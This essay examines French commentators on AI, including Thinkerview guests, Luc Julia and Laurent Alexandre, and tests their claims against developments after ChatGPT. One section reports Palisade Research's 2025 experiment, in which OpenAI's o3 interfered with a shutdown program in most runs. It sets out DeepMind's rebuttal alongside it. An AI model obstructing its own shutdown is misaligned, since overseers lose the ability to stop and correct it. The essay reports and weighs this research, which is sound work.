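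Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vive l'arbitre libre* describes a hard case for Koenig. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that AI could have told him earlier that he was gay and spared him a lot of distress. The reviewer accepts this but argues, like Koenig, that such algorithms also eliminate chance, and that people need a protected right to wander, live on the margins and dissent. This argument may not console a teenager in Harari's position.

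Koenig's argument about the loss of judgement seems strongest for systems that set the user's goal as well as the means of reaching it. A viewer who lets YouTube play the next video has chosen much less than a driver who uses a navigation app. The driver has chosen the destination, and handing over the route may even free up attention for other decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since made part of the right to wander law by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that is not based on profiling the user.

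Koenig also wants people to own their personal data. GenerationLibre set out the idea in a 2018 report, *Mes data sont à moi* ("My data are mine"). Platforms now take data in exchange for a service, under terms that almost nobody reads. With a property right, people could license their data for a price, or keep the data private and pay for the service. An intermediary could negotiate for thousands of people at once.

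The main objection is that a property right would let people sell their privacy, and that the poorest people would sell first. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, rejected ownership in a 2014 study and preferred a personal right to control how others use one's data. European law lets people withdraw consent, but an owner who sells something normally can't take it back. Koenig could answer that licences can expire. The payments would also be small. Facebook's revenue per European user was a little over $40 in 2019, so handing over all of it would have given each person less than $4 a month. Much of the data, such as a message or a family's genes, concerns several people, so it is unclear who would own it.

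The proposal also does little to address Koenig's first worry. A system can use behavioural data sold by people like me to predict what I will watch, and fair payment would not make its advice less tempting.

### Jean: testing and explaining

Aurélie Jean, a computational scientist and entrepreneur, is less troubled by delegation itself. In The Agility Effect's *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them*, she says algorithms frighten people partly because they are intangible and everywhere at once. De Maupeou (2021) interviewed her about *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* ("Do algorithms make the law?") and presents her as an advocate of rules for the "algorithmic jungle" who thinks understanding algorithms is the best way to avoid being dominated by them.

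Bayart had explained at the Sorbonne how unrepresentative data produce bias. Bias can also come from a program's design, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a clear case in American hospitals in 2019. A program chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated the Black patients as healthier. It did not use race, and it predicted costs accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers estimated that correcting the error would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

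Cases like this explain why Jean puts the responsibility on makers. A rejected patient cannot see the bias, because it shows up only when many patients are compared. The developers have the data to make that comparison, and they chose what the program should predict. They can test it before release and again in use, and they can calculate which factors drive its decisions even when it has learned its own rules. But explaining a decision does not justify it. A bank might explain perfectly why it refuses loans in a poor district, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

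### Krim: someone else's computer

On 17 May 2021 the French government announced a cloud policy allowing French companies to run American software for the state under licence. Tariq Krim, the founder of the web start-up Netvibes, responded with an e-book, *Lettre à ceux qui veulent faire tourner la France*, whose full title addresses those who want to run France on someone else's computer. In it he describes the policy as the crossing of a Rubicon and says he first thought of calling the book a requiem for digital sovereignty.

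Two years later, in *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, Krim (2023) gave his account of how France got there. Its telecoms industry declined, the state lost its own computing expertise, and growth came to depend on American platforms' services. Alexandre had also complained that Europe was behind, but he blamed regulation, while Krim blamed decisions by French governments and industry.

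The clearest French case is the Health Data Hub, which the state created in 2019 to make health records available for research, including with AI. It chose Microsoft's cloud without a dedicated call for tenders. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État refused to suspend the project but acknowledged that such a request was possible. The health minister promised to leave Microsoft within two years. In early 2024 the data protection authority nevertheless authorised a new database on Microsoft's cloud for three years, and regretted that no supplier beyond the reach of foreign law could meet the requirements.

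This supports Krim's view that dependence reinforces itself. Each contract goes to the supplier that is ready, and French suppliers never get the large customer that would make them ready. But it also shows that his remedy would have made researchers wait. It is hard to judge how long a wait the risk justifies, because a legal power to demand data is not evidence that anyone has used it on French patients.

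Krim concludes from the war in Ukraine that France needs digital resilience built on local companies. Ukraine's experience partly contradicts this. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law to allow state data to be stored abroad, and it then moved large amounts to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles. Local servers protect a country if a foreign supplier cuts it off, but they are vulnerable to bombing.

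### Mhalla: companies in the war

Mhalla, a political scientist, starts from the same war. In *Technopolitique* (2024) she argues that the technology giants have become political and military powers as well as very large businesses, because they own infrastructure that armies and public debate depend on. She describes them as closely tied to the American state, though sometimes at odds with it.

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the obvious example. Ukrainian forces relied on it from the first weeks of the invasion. In 2022 Musk refused a request to activate it near Crimea for a naval drone attack, a decision a government would normally make. The following year, the American military signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. This fits Mhalla's picture of mutual dependence better than the simpler idea that companies replace states.

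### Refusal

Jean and Hoang want to improve the systems and Krim wants to change who runs them, but Éric Sadin would rather not have many of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, a Radical Anti-Humanism*, Jardinet (2019) introduces him as a philosopher who takes the ethics of AI beyond privacy to the future of civilisation. Sadin argues that AI has acquired the authority to state the truth about a situation and tell people what to do about it, which better privacy rules would not change. Navigation apps suggest routes, recruitment programs effectively decide who is hired, and warehouse systems give workers orders.

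La Quadrature du Net, whose co-founders Thinkerview had interviewed in 2013 and 2014, took a similar position on the scoring system that France's family benefits agency uses to decide which households to inspect for overpayments. Its analysis of older versions of the program, published in late 2023, showed that low income, unemployment and reliance on minimum benefits all raised a household's score. The agency replied that it was looking for errors, which are more common in complicated files. In October 2024 the association and its allies asked the Conseil d'État to strike the system down.

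Jean's approach would have exposed the same facts, and La Quadrature du Net needed the source code to make its case. But a test can confirm that poor families' files contain more errors, and the agency could then feel justified in continuing to inspect them. The association objects to singling out the poor, however accurate the prediction. This objection seems right for decisions where a mistake, or even a correct suspicion, affects people with little means to defend themselves. It is less persuasive for YouTube, which has to rank its videos by some rule.

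The remedies also conflict with each other. A French video platform trained to maximise viewing time would satisfy Krim but reproduce everything Hoang complains about. Tournesol scores videos hosted on Google's servers, and Google could make its work much harder. The rights Koenig proposes need a state strong enough to enforce them against companies as powerful as Mhalla describes, but the benefits agency is part of the state, and La Quadrature du Net fears giving it more computing capacity.

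Thinkerview itself has a stake in how platforms rank videos. It linked its 2017 interview with Alexandre on YouTube, Facebook and PeerTube, a free-software video network that no single company controls. But it built its audience of a million on YouTube. The ranking there has taken viewing time into account since 2012, which has probably helped two-hour interviews.

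## After ChatGPT: new interviews and a test of the old claims

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, millions of people were using a program that produced essays, computer code and advice on request, and several claims Alexandre and Julia had made before 2020 became much easier to test.

There is no confirmed Thinkerview interview on AI from after that date. There is also no confirmed appearance by anyone from Pause IA, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, or from the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a Paris organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. This is only weak evidence that Sky ignored the subject, because the confirmed titles cover a small part of the channel's output.

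### How much room AI gets

The Movie Database lists 35 Thinkerview episodes in 2023, 35 in 2024 and 11 in early 2025. TheTVDB's *Season 12* (2024) lists the titles of ten, from 11 January to 14 March 2024, and its *Season 14* (2026) lists five more, from 8 January to 5 February 2026. None of these 15 interviews, which last about 37 hours in total, has AI in its title. Their subjects include migration, inflation, farming and the career of the television presenter Valérie Damidot.

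In 2017, at least two of the channel's 26 interviews were about AI, those with Alexandre and Villani. If AI had kept that share, there would be about a 30% chance that none of 15 episodes picked at random was about it. If one interview in five had been about AI, the chance would be below 4%. So the titles make it unlikely that AI came to dominate the channel after ChatGPT, but they can't show that it became a less common subject. These episodes also come from two short runs, and guests can spend half an hour on a subject the title doesn't mention. The interview of 5 February 2026, on "cognitive war", castes and lies, might well have touched on AI.

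The podcast site Metacast describes about 30 Thinkerview guests, mostly by their jobs, and none of the descriptions mentions AI. Roughly a third of the guests are politicians. Those whose work is closest to computing are Alexis Roussel, an executive at the privacy company Nym, and Sébastien Gouspillou, who mines bitcoin.

People who want to pause AI would suit Thinkerview's aim of hearing views that get little coverage, but they have found other hosts. Maxime Fournes, a co-founder of Pause IA, talked about cyberattacks, manipulated information and AI that escapes human control in *AI*, an episode of the IT company delaware's podcast, which usually discusses the technology's potential. He thinks the risks could be as devastating as the atomic bomb.

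### Julia's "never"

Julia's most testable claim, made to Colombain in January 2019, was that the self-driving car would never exist. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and it has expanded since. Baidu runs a similar service in China.

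A narrower version of the claim still stands, because nobody sells a level 5 car, the engineers' term for one that can drive itself anywhere a human driver could. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they drive themselves within a defined area and under defined conditions, and remote staff can advise them when they are stuck. But predicting that cars will never drive themselves everywhere is a much weaker forecast than predicting that they will never drive themselves at all, and a passenger in a driverless taxi could reasonably feel that the stronger forecast has failed. Even Renault, which Julia joined as chief scientific officer in 2021, tested self-driving minibuses with the Chinese company WeRide at the Roland-Garros tennis tournament in 2024.

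His claim that each system handles only one task has fared worse. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, but it used two programs built for mathematics, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. The same kind of model can also translate text, write code and summarise contracts.

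Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of text, so Julia could reply that it still does only one thing. But if predicting text is enough to do all this work, having a single task no longer limits what a system can do, and his conclusion that fear was misplaced depended on that limit. This also makes it harder to defend his more recent advice against building very large systems, quoted in the headline of Delano's *There’s no point in developing these big ‘things’ like OpenAI* (2025). Smaller models are cheaper and often good enough for a company with one job to automate, but the broad abilities came from the large ones.

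### Can a machine create?

Julia moved the argument to creativity. According to Thinkers50's *Luc Julia*, his 2026 book *The AI Illusion: Why Machines Aren't Creative* contrasts generative AI's technical abilities with its promoters' exaggerated claims and covers the technology's environmental costs.

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a result is either new and correct or it isn't. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which works in a loop:

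1. People supply a problem and a program that scores any proposed solution.
2. A language model writes many variants of the code for a solution.
3. The scoring program ranks them.
4. The best variants go back to the language model, which tries to improve on them.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. The saving is tiny, but mathematicians had been looking for such shortcuts for over 50 years. AI systems have since taken a much larger step by proving research conjectures that specialists had left open.

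Julia can fairly object that people chose AlphaEvolve's problem and wrote the scoring program, though a mathematician who solves a problem set by a colleague also gets credit for creativity. He is wrong if he means that machines produce nothing new. If he means that they have no intentions or taste, he may be right, but no result in mathematics or any other field could then count against his claim. That claim also tells us little about how machines will affect mathematicians, illustrators or translators.

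### What is the accuracy of ChatGPT?

Julia also quotes an accuracy figure for ChatGPT. It probably comes from an early 2023 study by Yejin Bang and colleagues, in which ChatGPT averaged 63.41% accuracy across ten categories of reasoning.

Bang and colleagues got the 63% figure by averaging ChatGPT's scores on sets of logic, spatial, mathematical and common-sense problems, many of them chosen to be difficult. It doesn't measure how much of what ChatGPT tells people is true. A system that scored 90% in five categories and 37% in the other five would get almost the same average, but its reliability would depend on the kind of question a user asked. The researchers also tested the version of ChatGPT available that winter, which did badly on school mathematics and no longer exists. Current models still invent facts, so the warning is sound, but the 2023 figure doesn't describe them.

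### Can people still stop the machine?

Julia's reassurance also depended on people staying in control as the tools became more general. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested a small part of that assumption in 2025. It gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program and carried on in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven of 100.

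Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had received conflicting orders, since they had also been told to finish the problems. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but it is less reassuring about control, because people often give unclear orders and a system can obstruct a shutdown without such an instinct. Neither experiment comes close to the catastrophe Fournes fears. But if Julia is to maintain that such fears are misplaced, he now has to explain results like these, and comparing AI to a calculator doesn't explain them.

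### Alexandre: right about prices, less so about people

Alexandre's first premise, that machine intelligence would become almost free, has held up very well. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 estimated that the price of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in under two years.

His second claim was that the least able people would fall behind first. The evidence for this is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The inexperienced and low-skilled gained the most and the best hardly gained at all, which is close to the opposite of what Alexandre expected. But in an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that AI advice improved the results of owners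 who were already doing well by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. This is probably because the support agents received suggestions for well-defined problems, whereas the business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Alexandre's worry seems better founded for open-ended work.

The effect on total employment is harder to see. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Companies may have stopped hiring beginners because AI can do their work, but technology firms were also cutting back after the pandemic, and the study could only partly correct for that. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard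 linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024.

White-collar hiring in the United States remained weak in 2026, and how much of this is due to AI is still disputed. French legislators were also uncertain. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026) records a round table on 8 April with economists and a forecaster from Unédic, which manages unemployment insurance. Its title consists of two questions, about what to expect from AI in the job market and whether anyone can know.

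Alexandre's forecast for medicine is partly right about what AI can do, but so far wrong about its effect on the profession. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored barely higher than those who could not, while GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But written cases leave out the physical examination, the frightened patient and the legal responsibility. Forecasters have predicted the end of radiology as a profession since about 2016, yet it was still short of staff in the United States in 2025. Alexandre's forecast for orthodontists runs to 2030, so it can't be judged yet.

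### "Don't study any more"

In 2025 Alexandre and the economist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Don't study any more"), which urges young people to learn by means other than long degrees. The payroll data give this some support, since many of the beginners who can't find work are graduates in subjects such as programming. A student who starts a seven-year course today also has to guess what a profession will look like in the 2030s.

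But the choice depends on what happens to people who don't study. In the early 2020s, according to the French statistics office, Insee, about one in ten recent leavers with a higher-education diploma was unemployed, against more than four in ten of those who left with almost no qualifications. Part of that gap reflects who goes to university. Even so, the advice would make sense for most 18-year-olds only if AI harmed graduates enormously and everyone else very little. If AI makes good judgement more valuable, as the Kenyan experiment suggests, some of them may need more education. The advice fits better with Alexandre's old belief that school adds little to what people inherit. He himself studied medicine, then went to Sciences Po, HEC and the École nationale d'administration.

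### The dispute over Julia

On 18 June 2025 the French Senate's economic affairs committee heard Julia as an expert on AI. The notice sent to members (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025) described him as the designer of Siri and chief scientific officer of Renault.

That summer Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, published a video about the hearing called *Luc Julia au Sénat : autopsie d'un grand n'importe quoi*, roughly "autopsy of a load of nonsense". He attacked Julia's technical claims and Julia's account of his own part in creating Siri. The newspaper *Libération* looked into the affair and found some of the criticisms exaggerated.

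Both sides of the dispute over Julia's role in Siri have some evidence. Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault* dates his arrival at SRI International, a Californian research institute, to 1994. Maddyness, a news site about start-ups, credits him with creating in 1997 "the patents that 10 years later would become Siri". He did share SRI patents on finding information by voice with Adam Cheyer, who later founded the company Siri with Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber. But Julia was not a founder. Apple bought the company in 2010, and Julia then worked at Apple as director of Siri.

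Julia contributed to the research that preceded Siri and later ran Siri at Apple, so a critic who treats his connection with it as made up goes too far. "Designer of Siri" overstates his role, because it credits him with the work of the people who built the product. Renault's "co-creator of the Siri technology" is easier to defend. Julia isn't solely responsible for the shorter descriptions, since hosts like to mention a famous product in an introduction. Maddyness reports that he is annoyed when journalists still ask him about Siri, though also proud of what it became.

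The technical disagreement matters more than the job title. *Robots parleurs* (Anselin, 2026) reviews *La Parole aux machines*, Giraud's book on language models, which opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Anselin explains that these models appear to build an internal representation of what their text is about, instead of repeating memorised fragments at random.

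Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to propose legal moves. They then trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and it was usually right. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different position. The model's proposed moves changed to suit the new position.

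The experiment makes Julia's picture of a tool that only applies rules and data supplied by people look incomplete, because nobody had supplied the board to the model. But a board of 64 squares is far simpler than the world, and the experiment doesn't show that a model understands Othello as a player does.

### Confident speakers and active researchers

The hearing strengthened the complaint that French media prefer confident speakers to people who do research on AI. Thinkerview's record only partly supports it. Neither Alexandre nor Villani did research on AI, and both were already well known, but Thinkerview chose Filiol for an expertise in cryptanalysis that few television guests could match.

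Other outlets do invite researchers. In LaBRI's *Interview in the Science et Vie Special Issue on AI* (2025), a computer scientist in Bordeaux describes having answered journalists' questions about AI's effects on society for some time. The same researcher later spoke to a website for teenagers. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that specialised publications may look for researchers, while general programmes and parliamentary committees look for well-known people.

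Those programmes can reasonably be defended. Research on one type of neural network doesn't make somebody an authority on jobs or schools. Active researchers also disagree about the largest questions. Yoshua Bengio warns of extinction while Yann LeCun thinks such warnings are badly overdone, and both won the Turing Award for the same line of work. Julia has a doctorate and has run industrial laboratories, which many commentators have not. Giraud, who criticised him, is a philosopher and popular YouTuber, so a rule that only active researchers may speak would have excluded him too.

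The defence is stronger for a short television news item than for Thinkerview, where even a hesitant specialist has time to explain what is uncertain. Sky could also put a speaker like Julia opposite someone who trains language models.

### Influence

Thinkerview's million subscribers are a poor measure of its influence on the AI debate, because someone who subscribed for its Yellow Vests coverage may skip its interviews about AI. The timing of the early AI episodes doesn't suggest much influence, since Alexandre's Senate speech had spread widely before Sky interviewed him, and Villani was already working on his report.

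Scholars have paid some attention to the channel, but *La redécouverte d'un éthos journalistique avec la chaîne Youtube Thinkerview*, a 12-page article in the journal *Études digitales*, is about journalism and online communities. Giraud's effect on the AI debate is easier to trace. His video turned a parliamentary hearing into a national argument, *Libération* checked his accusations, and *La Vie des idées*, a site where academics review books, discussed his work at length. Hoang's Science4All has a fraction of Thinkerview's subscribers, but it has explained the safety of recommendation systems for years and has produced a working project, Tournesol.

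Franceinfo gave Julia's slogan a national audience in the week his book came out, in a format too short for much questioning. Many Thinkerview viewers would never subscribe to a channel about AI, so a long, well-prepared interview with Fournes or one of his critics could reach people whom Giraud and Hoang do not.
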